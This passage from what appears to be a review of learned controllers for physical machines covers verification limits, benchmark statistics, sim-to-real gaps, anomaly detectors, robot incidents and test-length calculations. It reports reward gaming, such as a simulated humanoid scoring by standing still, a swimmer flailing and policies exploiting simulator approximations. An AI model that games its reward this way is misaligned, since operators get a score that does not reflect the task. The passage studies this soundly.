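Cameras also make proof harder, because an engineer can state a range for a drone's height and speed, but it is much harder to define every image that a camera might produce on a wet runway at dusk. One of Ladner and colleagues' benchmarks uses a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from images. Its designers added a second neural network that generates the images from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier can check ranges of those four numbers instead of thousands of pixels. The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so it may not apply to snow, glare or a dirty lens.

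Proofs, like the guarantees of robust MPC and safety filters, hold only for the model of the machine. Engineers can include a range of friction coefficients or a bounded disturbance in the model, but a wider range makes the reachable sets larger and the proof harder.

The verification software can be wrong too. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues say their checks on rounding errors don't guarantee a correct result. The 2026 competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. Ladner and colleagues also tightened the rules for counterexamples, because an input very close to a limit can pass or fail depending on how the software rounds.

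With current tools, a demand for closed-loop proof would exclude many of the best-known learned policies. The Swift drone's policy has 31 inputs, the TCV tokamak's about 90 and ANYmal's more than 108, compared with a maximum of 12 in ARCH-COMP. A small controller with a few sensors on a well-understood machine is a much better candidate for proof, particularly if engineers choose a network and a training method that make verification easier. For a larger machine, they can try to prove that a simpler filter and fallback controller are safe instead. If they can't, an operator who insists on proof could not deploy the learned policy.

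## Do benchmark gains predict gains in service?

Safety filters, fallback controllers and proofs cost money, so an operator will first want to know whether a learned policy would do the job better than the controller already installed. Most of the published evidence comes from simulators. Advocates of learned policies treat gains in a simulator as an early sign of gains in service, and the policies that transferred from simulators to real walking robots and drones support this view. Critics reply that most of these comparisons can't show an operational benefit, because the researchers choose the simulator, the score and the baseline controller, which is seldom one that an operator runs.

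### What a benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark in reinforcement learning is a fixed set of simulated tasks on which researchers compare training methods. The MuJoCo tasks, named after their physics simulator, are among the most popular for control. In them, simple figures learn to hop, run or swim. Researchers typically train a policy a few times on each task, changing only the random seed (the number that sets the random choices in training), and report the average return.

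A simulated robot can earn a high return without learning its task. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) explain that the simulated humanoid earns 5 points for every step on which it hasn't fallen. It can collect almost 5,000 points by standing still for all 1,000 steps, yet an earlier paper had used 2,500 as its threshold for success. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) describe a simulated swimmer that could earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, so its learning curve rose although it never learned to swim properly.

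A single score can also hide a difference that matters to a plant operator. Suppose one policy saves 10% of the energy but breaks a temperature limit 40 times a month, and another saves 8% and never breaks it. If the score gives one point for each percent saved and deducts 0.05 points for each violation, both policies score 8. The operator needs to see the savings and the violations separately, along with the worst day and the present controller's results under the same conditions.

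### Random seeds and simple policies

Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times to control a simulated running figure, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different algorithms. Ten runs can be split into two fives in 126 ways, so one striking split doesn't show how often this happens. Still, some papers at the time averaged fewer than five runs. Scores also depended on the software. With the same settings, three published implementations of one algorithm scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on this task.

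*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) gives a common formula for the uncertainty:

95% interval = mean ± 1.96 × σ / √n

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of training runs. If σ is 30% of the mean, five runs give an interval of ±26% and 100 runs give ±6%. The first figure is too optimistic, because five runs also give only a rough estimate of σ. The usual correction replaces 1.96 with 2.78, which widens the interval to ±37%. A 10% improvement measured over five runs could easily be luck.

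Mania and colleagues asked whether the MuJoCo tasks needed deep networks. Their policies just multiplied the state readings by a fixed table of weights, much like the proportional part of a PID controller with many inputs. To train a policy, they ran the task with a small random change to the weights, ran it again with the opposite change, and moved the weights towards whichever version scored better. On the humanoid task, this method found policies with an average return of over 11,500, the highest reported until then.

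After a million steps, these simple policies beat PPO, a popular policy-gradient method, on three of four tasks, but on a two-legged walker they scored 894 and PPO scored about 3,500. Their results also varied with the random seed. Over 100 seeds, training succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% of the time on the walker, and some humanoids hopped on one leg or walked backwards. Recht concludes that the benchmarks seem to be more about exploiting MuJoCo's approximations than about learning to walk sensibly. This is a stronger criticism of the benchmarks than of deep RL, since the engineers behind ANYmal and Swift each modelled a particular machine and then tested their policies on the machine itself.

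In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how much chance could distort published rankings. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small samples of the runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. The published medians were often much too high or too low, and the published ranking of one pair of algorithms was probably wrong. Estimating the median reliably took 50 to 100 runs, but most papers used 3 to 10.

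Few laboratories could do that many runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting confidence intervals, the whole distribution of scores, and the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. It is good for ranking algorithms because unusual runs don't affect it much, but it is a poor choice on its own for a safety argument because it discards the worst quarter of the runs.

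### What has changed since

Faster simulators have made it practical to do more training runs. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained every standard method with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 because the first runs happened to give similar results. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) provides shared records of training runs, so researchers can compare their methods with rival ones without rebuilding the software. Some researchers also check their own results more carefully. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) added six seeds to its original three and reported intervals around the interquartile mean.

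*Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, argues that trustworthy confidence intervals need at least 100 random seeds for each algorithm and task, which would take 20 to 50 times more computing. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* says that small numbers of seeds are still common in practice.

An interval around the average also doesn't measure how often training fails. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO 100 times on each of 59 tasks. On one of them, swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of the runs failed. More runs would narrow the interval, but about 30% would still fail. That is a serious risk for an operator who trains one policy on a live plant. It matters less to engineers who can train many policies in a simulator, test them all and install the best one with frozen weights.

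Running more seeds doesn't correct for a badly tuned baseline either. In *CRAX*'s tests, changing one PPO setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised three methods' scores on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, moving them ahead of a method that had outscored them. A researcher who tuned only the favoured method could therefore report a large, statistically solid gain that was weak evidence of a better method.

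### Three systems for managing computer clusters

In *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) tested how much results depend on which controller a learned one is compared with. Large online services run on clusters, groups of computers that share work. A controller decides how many copies of each program to run and which computer does each job. Researchers have proposed using reinforcement learning here for over a decade, but operators still rely mostly on hand-tuned rules. The usual explanation is that learned policies cope badly with late readings and changing workloads.

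Khilji and colleagues chose three influential systems:

- DeepRM, which allocates computing resources to jobs;
- Decima, which schedules jobs whose stages depend on one another;
- an autoscaler by Rossi and colleagues, which adds and removes copies of a program as demand changes. It learns a table instead of a neural network, so it isn't deep RL.

They tested each system under three disturbances: late readings, a workload with more very long jobs, and small deliberate errors in the policy's inputs. Before testing each of the nine combinations, they registered a prediction that the learned policy's performance would drop more than a conventional method's. In the table, a positive number means the learned policy did better, measured in that system's own units.

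| System and opponent | No disturbance | Late readings | More long jobs | Input errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM against a packing rule | +24.5 | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
| Decima against a fixed division of the cluster | 3.0% better | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |
| Autoscaler against the rule supplied with its simulator | −85.8 | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |
| Autoscaler against a realistic controller | −31.6 | +23.0 | −52.4 | −36.8 |

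Seven of the nine predictions failed because the learned policy outperformed the baseline supplied with its software. The two that held were both for the autoscaler, which already performed worse than its baseline without any disturbance.

Some of these failures are poor evidence that learned policies are robust, because they show mainly that the baselines were weak. The rule supplied with the autoscaler's simulator compares demand with a threshold. When its readings were ten seconds old, it kept reacting to conditions that had already passed and swung between the minimum and maximum number of copies of the program. These swings repeatedly overloaded the program, and the learned policy beat the rule by 965 cost units.

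Khilji and colleagues then built a controller that follows the specification of the standard autoscaler in Kubernetes, the most widely used software for running clusters. It sets the number of copies in proportion to demand, so if four copies are 75% busy and the target is 50%, it increases the number to six. It ignores differences of less than 10% from the target and waits five minutes before removing copies. Against this controller, the learned policy's lead under late readings fell from 965 to 23, and it lost in the other three conditions. Across the eight configurations of this controller that they tried, the learned policy never led by more than 62. When the target was 60% or higher, the controller won even with late readings.

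Part of DeepRM's lead also came from how the test handled outdated choices. When readings arrived late, the scheduler it was compared with did nothing in 69% of the steps because its choice, based on old readings, no longer applied. When Khilji and colleagues let that scheduler fall back on the first job that fitted, DeepRM still won, but its lead shrank by 63%.

A weakness of the predictions is that they were about which controller's performance would drop more, while the tests measured which performed better. With errors in its inputs, DeepRM's lead fell from 24.5 to 23.6, a change well within the uncertainty. The prediction failed because DeepRM started with a large lead, so the result is weak evidence of how well it tolerates errors.

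Decima raises a different problem because outsiders can't check its reported gain with the released software. Its developers reported a 21% improvement over tuned scheduling rules on a real cluster of 25 computers, but the software they released contains only a simulator and lacks the strongest rival scheduler. Khilji and colleagues used that software to train a new policy. It did 3.0% better than a fixed division of the cluster, the strongest conventional opponent in the released evaluation. This result doesn't refute the 21%, because the opponent, the test environment and the trained network were all different.

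Decima also beat a second rule, which favours the job with the least work remaining. Under all three disturbances, this rule lost by more than the fixed division did, although Khilji and colleagues call it a stronger opponent. The result for late readings also depended on the size of the delay. At a quarter of the standard delay, the fixed division did better than Decima in 24 of 30 trials.

The autoscaler's result also depended on whether it kept learning while it ran, as the published version does. When Khilji and colleagues froze its policy, its lead of 965 with late readings became a deficit of 234. An operator who wanted a frozen policy could not rely on the published result.

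Khilji and colleagues blame publishing incentives that reward gains over convenient baselines. That is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. They also studied only three systems, two of which share some developers, and their simulators leave out much of what happens in a real cluster, such as programs competing for the same hardware. Although their results don't show that learned policies are worse than conventional ones, they show that changing the baseline can remove almost all of a large published advantage. This can happen just as easily with a cooling plant.

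### Evidence from service

Video streaming provides an unusually direct test of whether simulator gains carry over to service. A streaming service must repeatedly choose a picture quality that the viewer's connection can handle. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial that randomly assigned viewing sessions to different algorithms and streamed 14.2 years of video to 56,000 users over eight months. Sophisticated and learned algorithms that had done well in simulators struggled to beat a simple rule based on how much video was already in the viewer's buffer. The best algorithm combined classical control with a learned predictor of the network, trained on data from the service itself.

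This is strong evidence that a simulator can mislead, but the result may not apply to systems that are easier to simulate than the internet. Engineers can also build better simulators. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes one at Facebook that used more than 100,000 recordings from the company's streaming sessions.

Some field trials do show learned policies outperforming well-tuned existing controllers. BCOOLER, for example, used about 9% and 13% less energy than tuned rules at its two sites. This is much stronger evidence of operational benefit than a benchmark score, because the plant, the weather and the existing controller were all real. But such trials are few and short, whereas a benchmark can supply thousands of simulated runs. Field trials therefore measure operational benefit less precisely than benchmarks measure performance in a simulator.

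Field trials can also be biased. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) describes this problem in trials that cover only part of a building, and *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates* (2026) identifies heat moving between neighbouring zones as a source of bias. Suppose a new controller lets one office warm to 25 °C while the offices around it stay at 23 °C. Some of the heat passes through the walls and is removed by the neighbours' cooling. The trial records a saving in the first office but misses the extra energy used next door. BCOOLER controlled whole chiller plants, so this problem affects its results much less.

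Simulators can predict real results well if researchers check them against the machine. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reviews such checks for policies that control robots. One learned simulator's scores correlated at 0.989 with real results across eight policies. Another ranked conditions fairly well but underestimated how often the robot would succeed. An operator could use a simulator like that to choose between two policies, but not to predict how much the better one would save. Where the correlation was low, adding simulated trials to real ones gave no extra precision. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) likewise argues that researchers should use paired trials to show that a simulator is useful, instead of assuming so from its realistic graphics.

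### What would settle the disagreement

Khilji and colleagues ask for four things: baseline controllers good enough for production, disturbances that researchers register before testing, publication criteria that reward reproducible evidence from operation, and separate reports of each operational measure. The autoscaler shows why separate reports matter. Its cost formula gave 90% of the weight to meeting the service's performance targets, 9% to computing resources and 1% to the number of scaling changes. In an undisturbed test window, the learned policy made roughly 1,500 changes and the simpler rule made 56, but this difference barely affected the total cost. If each change had meant starting or stopping a chiller, the policy would have been unusable.

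For a cooling plant, a convincing trial would begin with engineers tuning the existing controller and, if possible, an MPC controller. The researchers would list the disturbances in advance, such as a thermometer that reads 1 °C too high, late data or a chiller out of service. They could introduce the safe ones on the plant and try the others in a simulator. The controllers would take turns running the whole plant, and the researchers would report the energy used, the violations of each limit, the equipment starts and the hours spent under a fallback controller.

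If the researchers also published the simulator's predicted saving before each trial, the trial would test the simulator too. After a dozen or so trials on different plants, engineers could calculate how closely predicted savings match real ones, which they can't do from benchmark scores alone.

Such trials take time, especially when the gain is small. If the researchers compare the controllers on pairs of similar days, the smallest number of pairs that could distinguish a saving from zero is roughly

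pairs of days = (1.96 × σ / saving)²

where σ is now the standard deviation of the difference between the two days in a pair. If σ is 10%, a 6% saving needs about 11 pairs and a 3% saving about 43. The real numbers would be higher, because neighbouring days have similar weather and a trial of the minimum length would miss a genuine saving about half the time.

Researchers have begun comparing the two main alternatives in the field. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) covers heating and cooling in homes, where mistakes do little harm and researchers can repeat a trial in many similar buildings. Neither is true of chemical plants or power grids, so good comparisons there will take longer.

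## Does a trained policy hold up outside its training conditions?

A field trial can show that a learned policy saves energy over one summer, but in later years the plant will have heatwaves, worn pumps and faulty sensors that the trial didn't include. Supporters of learned policies argue that more data and a widely randomised simulator can cover the conditions that matter. Sceptics reply that accidents tend to happen in rare conditions nobody thought to include. Experiments on real machines partly support both sides. A policy can cope with larger disturbances than those it was trained on, yet fail because the simulator left out one small detail of the machine.

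### Nine challenges

In 2019 Dulac-Arnold and colleagues listed nine difficulties that real systems add to the simulated tasks on which researchers usually develop their methods:

- the policy may have to learn from fixed logs of another controller;
- experience on the real system is scarce;
- there are many sensor readings and possible actions;
- the system has safety limits;
- sensors show only part of the system's state, and the system changes over time;
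- the reward is incomplete or combines several goals;
- operators want to understand the policy's decisions;
- the policy has to act at the speed of the system;
- sensors, actuators or rewards respond late.

Delays are a good example of how a small difference can ruin a good controller. Suppose a room is 1 degree too warm, and at each step the controller removes exactly the error it reads. With an up-to-date reading, the error is gone after one step. If every reading is one step old, the error goes

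1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …

and never settles. If the readings are two steps old, the swings grow. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, describe a more dangerous version, in which a power-grid policy switches several breakers in quick succession without allowing for the time they take to respond, and causes a short circuit. The usual remedy is to give the policy its recent readings and actions, so that it can learn how long an action takes to have an effect.

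Wear is harder to deal with because there may be no sensor for it. As a pump wears, the same command moves less water. The policy gets the same readings as before, chooses the same action and gets a different result. A policy with memory can sometimes work out the hidden condition from the results of its recent actions, but only if those actions reveal it. If a pump has been idle all winter, the policy has no recent results to show how well it will run on the first hot day.

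### Testing the challenges one at a time and together

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, simulated all the challenges except the need for explanations. The four tasks were swinging a pole upright on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. They trained two leading algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, on each task with five random seeds.

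Disturbances added one at a time varied widely in how much they lowered scores. Scores fell as delays in sensor readings or actions grew, but delayed rewards did little harm until the delay reached about 100 steps, except on the humanoid. Adding useless sensor readings hardly affected final scores on most tasks. Sensors that froze or dropped out did serious damage, although brief freezes were less harmful than brief dropouts.

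They then combined mild versions of the disturbances. Readings and actions each arrived three steps late, for example, and sensors had a 1% chance of freezing or dropping out for a step. With any one of these mild disturbances, the algorithms had still come close to their best scores. D4PG's average scores with all of them together were much lower:

| Task | No disturbance | Mild | Medium | Severe |
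|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walking | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged walking | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid walking | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

If nine disturbances each independently lowered a policy's score by 5%, about 63% of the score would remain. The four-legged robot kept more than that, but the humanoid kept only 11%. The disturbances probably make each other worse on an unstable machine, since a late correction does more harm when noise has already pushed the machine off balance. Engineers who test only one disturbance at a time can therefore greatly overestimate how well a policy will perform in service.

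These scores come from policies that trained under the same disturbances, so the table mainly shows how hard it is to learn in such conditions. In a separate test, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues examined unexpected changes more directly. They took D4PG policies that had trained without disturbances and changed one physical property, such as pole length or ground friction. In many cases the policy failed completely. But the algorithms in these tests had no special protection against such changes, and newer methods have done much better on some real machines.

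### When the machine differs from the simulator

*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a 2025 review, separates the reality gap itself from the performance gap, which is the resulting difference in a policy's score:

performance gap = | expected score in the simulator − expected score on the machine |

The review argues that a simulator can't copy the real world exactly and doesn't need to. A simulator can get many details wrong and still produce a good policy if those details don't matter for the task.

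One detail did matter for a small boat that collects floating waste. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) ran 210 trials in a simulator and 210 matching trials on the water, with 15 targets in each of 14 conditions. A trial counted as a success if the boat passed within 15 cm of the target on its first approach.

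In early experiments, the team found that the boat's control unit limited how quickly the thrust could change, and that their simulator lacked this limit. They added it for their main policy and trained a second policy without it to measure the effect. Some of the results were:

| Condition | Success in simulator | Success on the water | Unnecessary turning on the water (radians) | Energy measure on the water |
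|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 100% | 100% | 0.18 | 33 |
| Position readings 0.1 seconds late | 100% | 100% | 0.21 | 33 |
| Policy trained without the thrust limit | 93% | 73% | 2.15 | 64 |
| Both of the above | 67% | 60% | 2.06 | 64 |
| One thruster at half strength | 100% | 93% | 0.32 | 53 |
| Weight 20 cm off-centre | 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 42 |
| Weaker thruster, off-centre weight and camera errors together | 100% | 100% | 0.63 | 55 |

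The main policy worked well beyond its training conditions. Its training varied the thrust by at most 10% and the centre of mass by 5 cm, yet it almost always succeeded with one thruster at half strength. It also handled several disturbances at once, unlike the policies in the 2020 experiments, although it used more energy. This is good evidence for randomisation.

The second policy's results support the sceptics, because training with varied weight and thrust had not prepared it for a limit missing from its simulator. With only 15 attempts per condition, the drop from 15 successes to 11 could be luck, but luck is a much less plausible explanation for a twelvefold increase in unnecessary turning. The engineers could easily fix the problem once they knew about the limit, but to find the limit they had to measure the signals coming out of a proprietary control unit.

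A small gap between simulated and real performance doesn't mean that a policy is good. The boat did worst on the water when its readings were late and its policy had been trained without the thrust limit, but the gap was only seven percentage points because the simulator had correctly predicted a bad result. The boat is also slow and stable, so it can recover from some mistakes. After one missed approach it turned round and reached the target, whereas a humanoid that makes a similar mistake may fall over.

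### When the inputs are unfamiliar

Even if the simulator represents the machine correctly, a policy can also fail in a situation that never came up in training. Engineers call both problems distribution shift, meaning that the policy faces inputs or dynamics unlike those in its training.

In 2025 a Unitree H1 humanoid belonging to REK, a US company that stages robot fights, thrashed about while hanging from a crane. The crane collapsed and the robot narrowly missed nearby technicians, according to *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. Dynamic Business quotes Cix Liv of REK on the cause: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". A balancing policy relies on the ground pushing back when the robot moves a leg. Without that force, the sensors keep registering an error,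 and the policy may respond with larger and larger movements.

This is a plausible but weak example of a physical system encountering unfamiliar inputs. Liv's explanation doesn't establish that REK trained the policy with deep RL, and Futurism found it unclear whether the video was part of a publicity stunt.

Zhou and colleagues ran a more controlled test with video games. Their agent watched a game running on another computer through a camera and played it through a physical interface. They report that an agent trained in simulation lost 1,160% in performance relative to human level when they moved it to this equipment. An agent trained directly on the equipment reached about 49% of human level after 10 million steps. The first agent's loss shows that a task can become much harder for a policy even when the rules of the task stay the same. The equipment changed both the images and the way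 actions reached the game, so the experiment can't separate the effect of unfamiliar images from the effect of the new controls.

### When the reward leaves something out

A policy can also do exactly what its training rewarded and still behave in a way its operators dislike. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that owners are often unsure what they want to optimise. They train a policy on one measure, then discover others they also need to maintain.

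On a real aircraft, the X-62A, the policy closed in too fast for a gunshot, though pilots noticed the problem in testing and it did no harm. A cooling plant policy rewarded only for low energy use could similarly switch the chillers on and off until they wore out.

The 2020 experiments included a simple way to add safety limits to a reward:

combined reward = (1 − α) × task reward + α × number of limits satisfied

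As α increased, the policies broke fewer limits, but when α was too high they did the task badly. An engineer can tune this balance only for limits that somebody has written down.

A policy with a high average score can also fail on some machines, which matters to an operator with many of them. Suppose one policy scores 100 on nine robots and 0 on a tenth, while another scores 85 on all ten. The first has the higher average, 90 against 85, but it fails on one robot. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest also looking at the conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst results. For the worst tenth, it is 0 for the first policy and 85 for the second.

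A better simulator doesn't solve this problem, because the policy would perform just as well on the wrong goal. A detector of unfamiliar inputs may not flag it either, since the readings can be normal. Experienced operators who watch the policy before it takes control are more likely to notice it.

### Deliberate errors and unusual opponents

Tests with random noise don't show how a policy handles errors chosen to make it fail. Researchers have found that small changes to the observations can make policies with excellent average scores fail. An opponent that behaves unusually can also beat a policy that wins nearly all its ordinary games.

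Average scores give little warning that a policy is vulnerable to deliberate errors in its inputs. If one in a thousand possible errors makes a policy fail, 100 random tests will miss the weakness about 90% of the time, while an attacker needs to find only one such error. The boat's policy succeeded every time with large random errors in the target's position in the camera image, but that is weak evidence that it would withstand deliberate ones. The risk also depends on who can influence the inputs. An attacker would first need access to a cooling plant's sensors, whereas other drivers affect a car's inputs all day, and some of them behave strangely without meaning harm.

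### Robust training and adaptation

Ordinary domain randomisation maximises the average return over the physical conditions ξ. Robust training instead looks for the policy with the highest value of

the lowest expected return for any ξ in a chosen set

Suppose a fast gait scores 100 on dry floors and 20 on wet ones, while a careful gait scores 70 on both. If 90% of the training floors are dry, the fast gait averages 92 and ordinary randomisation favours it. Robust training favours the careful gait because its worst score is 70 instead of 20. But the careful gait performs worse on dry floors, which are more common, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues say that robustly trained policies tend to be too cautious. Like ordinary randomisation, robust training prepares a policy only for the conditions that engineers include.

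Disturbing a robot's joints directly during training is one way to prepare a policy for physics that nobody has modelled. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) uses neural networks to generate these disturbances. In a simulated test that added joint stiffness missing from the training, two of the policies trained with ordinary randomisation collapsed completely and another made no forward progress. Policies trained with the new method also worked on a real humanoid, TOCABI, without further training, but the stiffness test took place only in simulation.

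*RobustRLlib* (2026), a library of 17 robust-training algorithms, notes that many existing approaches to the reality gap are specific to one task and address particular kinds of mismatch. An engineer still has to guess which kinds the machine will encounter.

A robot that adapts using its recent history relies less on a single cautious policy. The four-legged robots that learned from a teacher with information hidden from them adapt this way, inferring ground conditions from their latest sensor readings. Their weights can stay frozen, but the network learns to recognise only the kinds of change included in its training.

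*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that policies should keep learning after deployment, because robots wear out and encounter things that no simulator contained. This could help with slow changes such as wear, but the policy would need protection that doesn't depend on its weights, such as Real-DRL's separate teacher.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

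A policy doesn't have to handle every condition if the system can recognise an unfamiliar one in time and switch to a safe response. One approach is to detect unfamiliar conditions from the policy's own uncertainty. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) trains the critic so that its value estimates vary more in those conditions. In tests of four-legged walking, this variance clearly separated normal conditions from a heavier load or a slippery floor. With ordinary training, the variance in normal and changed conditions overlapped too much to serve as a warning.

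The threshold covered 95% of the variation in normal conditions. If 5% of normal steps exceed it, a robot that makes 50 decisions a second will raise two or three false alarms every second. An operator would have to wait for several alarms in a row before acting, which would delay the response to a real problem.

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), in *RAPT*, tested a detector on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. It is a separate network that learns from simulation how the robot's sensor readings normally develop over time. For every reading, it estimates an expected value and a normal spread, then calculates how surprising the actual reading is:

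surprise = ½ × ((reading − expected value) / spread)² + log(spread) + constant

An error of 5 degrees makes the first term 12.5 for a knee angle that normally varies by 1 degree, but only 0.5 for a joint that normally varies by 5 degrees. Munn and colleagues set the alarm thresholds from three one-minute runs on the real robot. The detector raises an alarm if any one reading is too surprising or the average surprise across all readings is too high. They also added a simple check that each reading stays within its normal range.

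They then recorded 63 runs with problems such as pushes, collisions, extra weight, motor failures and late data, and 15 normal runs.

| Detector | Problems detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| RAPT with range check | 56 of 63 | 1 of 15 |
| RAPT alone | 54 of 63 | 1 of 15 |
| Three older detectors | 16 to 18 of 63 | 2 to 9 of 15 |

This is a large improvement on real hardware. The detector also found mistakes in the robot's set-up, such as badly tuned wrist controllers, so it is also useful before deployment. It still missed seven problems, and the researchers had chosen the problems themselves. The normal runs lasted at most ten minutes each, so one false alarm in 15 runs means at least one every two and a half hours of normal operation. That may be acceptable in a laboratory but not on a production line that stops at every alarm.

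*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated moon landing. Corrupted readings were easy to detect, but late readings and changes in the machine's dynamics were harder. The best detector for changed dynamics had to trade accuracy against speed. This is a serious limitation because delays and changed dynamics are among the main reasons policies fail outside training.

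The detector built by Munn and colleagues triggers responses that engineers have prepared, such as stopping or falling in a controlled way. They point out that it doesn't calculate safe actions or guarantee safety.

### Harm in incident records

Public incident records include several injuries caused by humanoid robots. In August 2026, a Unitree robot performing martial arts at a Chinese museum kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth, according to the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* describes a similar show in Xinjiang, held without clear barriers, where a humanoid reportedly hit a boy in the abdomen. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a humanoid in Chengdu collided with an elderly spectator and injured them.

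These accounts don't establish that a deep RL policy was in control. One could have been, since Munn and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a G1 to copy dances, and a policy could learn martial-arts moves the same way. If the museum's robot did run such a policy, the policy may have worked as intended. A reward for copying a kick doesn't depend on whether a child is standing in the way, so an incomplete reward could have caused the serious injury.

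The records are also unreliable. In May 2025, a Unitree H1 flailed during a test in a Chinese factory. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) says it attacked an engineer, while heise online's *Malfunction* reports that the engineers switched it off before it could injure anyone. The OECD's monitor, which uses AI-generated summaries, appears to have logged the same event a second time as *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory* (2025).

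An operator who wants to know how dangerous learned controllers are would need a rate:

accident rate = accidents caused by learned controllers / hours that learned controllers have run

The incident entries don't give the type of controller, so nobody can properly count the accidents involving each type. They also omit the hours of operation, which are needed to calculate an accident rate, since ten accidents in 10,000 hours is a far higher rate than ten in a billion hours.

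The lack of a confirmed case among these humanoid accidents is therefore weak evidence that deep RL is safe, and even weaker evidence for other machines. When a robot kicks a child, spectators film it, but when a policy overheats a chemical reactor, the only record may be an unplanned shutdown in the company's log. Interlocks and operators also stop many mistakes before they cause harm, so a plant can have no recorded accidents even if its policy often chooses dangerous actions.

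## How much testing would show that a learned controller is safe enough?

Incident records can't give an accident rate, but an operator could try to measure one by running a controller for a long time and counting its failures. Some engineers think that failure-free operation and millions of simulated tests can replace an understanding of how a network chooses its actions, much as an airline trusts an experienced pilot without knowing how the pilot's brain works. Others reply that serious failures need to be so rare that no practical test would reveal them. A short calculation settles part of this disagreement by showing which failure rates a test of a given length can rule out.

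### The length of a failure-free test

Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is

e^(−λt)

An operator wants to show that λ is below some limit r. If the true rate were r or higher, the probability of a test without failures would be at most e^(−rt). The operator makes the test long enough to bring this down to 5%:

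e^(−rt) = 0.05

t = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

About 3/r hours of testing without a failure give 95% confidence that a controller's failure rate is below r per hour, meaning that a controller with a higher rate would pass the test at most one time in 20.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours | One unit | A thousand comparable units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
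| One in ten thousand hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| One in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

If the controller fails once during the test, the total needed rises to about 4.7/r hours.

Testing alone can therefore be enough where failures do little harm. If a building's owner can accept one serious comfort failure every thousand hours, four months of operation without one would be enough. The four-year record of the ENEOS distillation column covers about 35,000 hours. Even if the policy was frozen throughout and never failed, this would rule out only failure rates above about one every 16 months. That bound is useful for a column with interlocks and operators, but it is far too weak for a controller whose failure could kill somebody.

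### What the calculation assumes

The last column of the table shows how easily the formula can mislead. A thousand cooling plants could satisfy the top row by running for three hours on one mild afternoon, but that would be little evidence of how they behave in hot weather.

The formula assumes that test conditions match those in service. A policy that fails only in extreme heat could accumulate 3 million failure-free hours over a winter. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability depends on where it runs, and that engineers had no way to calculate its reliability in one environment from results in another.

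It also assumes that the units provide independent evidence. A thousand chillers in one city share the same weather and power grid, so a heatwave that tests all of them at once is much closer to one trial of how they handle heatwaves than to a thousand.

The policy also has to stay the same throughout testing. Engineers kept changing the X-62A's software over its 21 flights, so the flights tested many different versions. The safety pilots never took over, which would rule out a takeover rate above about 13% per flight if the flights had been independent tests of one frozen policy.

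Finally, somebody has to record every failure, including those that an interlock stops, or the test will credit the interlock's reliability to the policy.

### Why very low rates are out of reach

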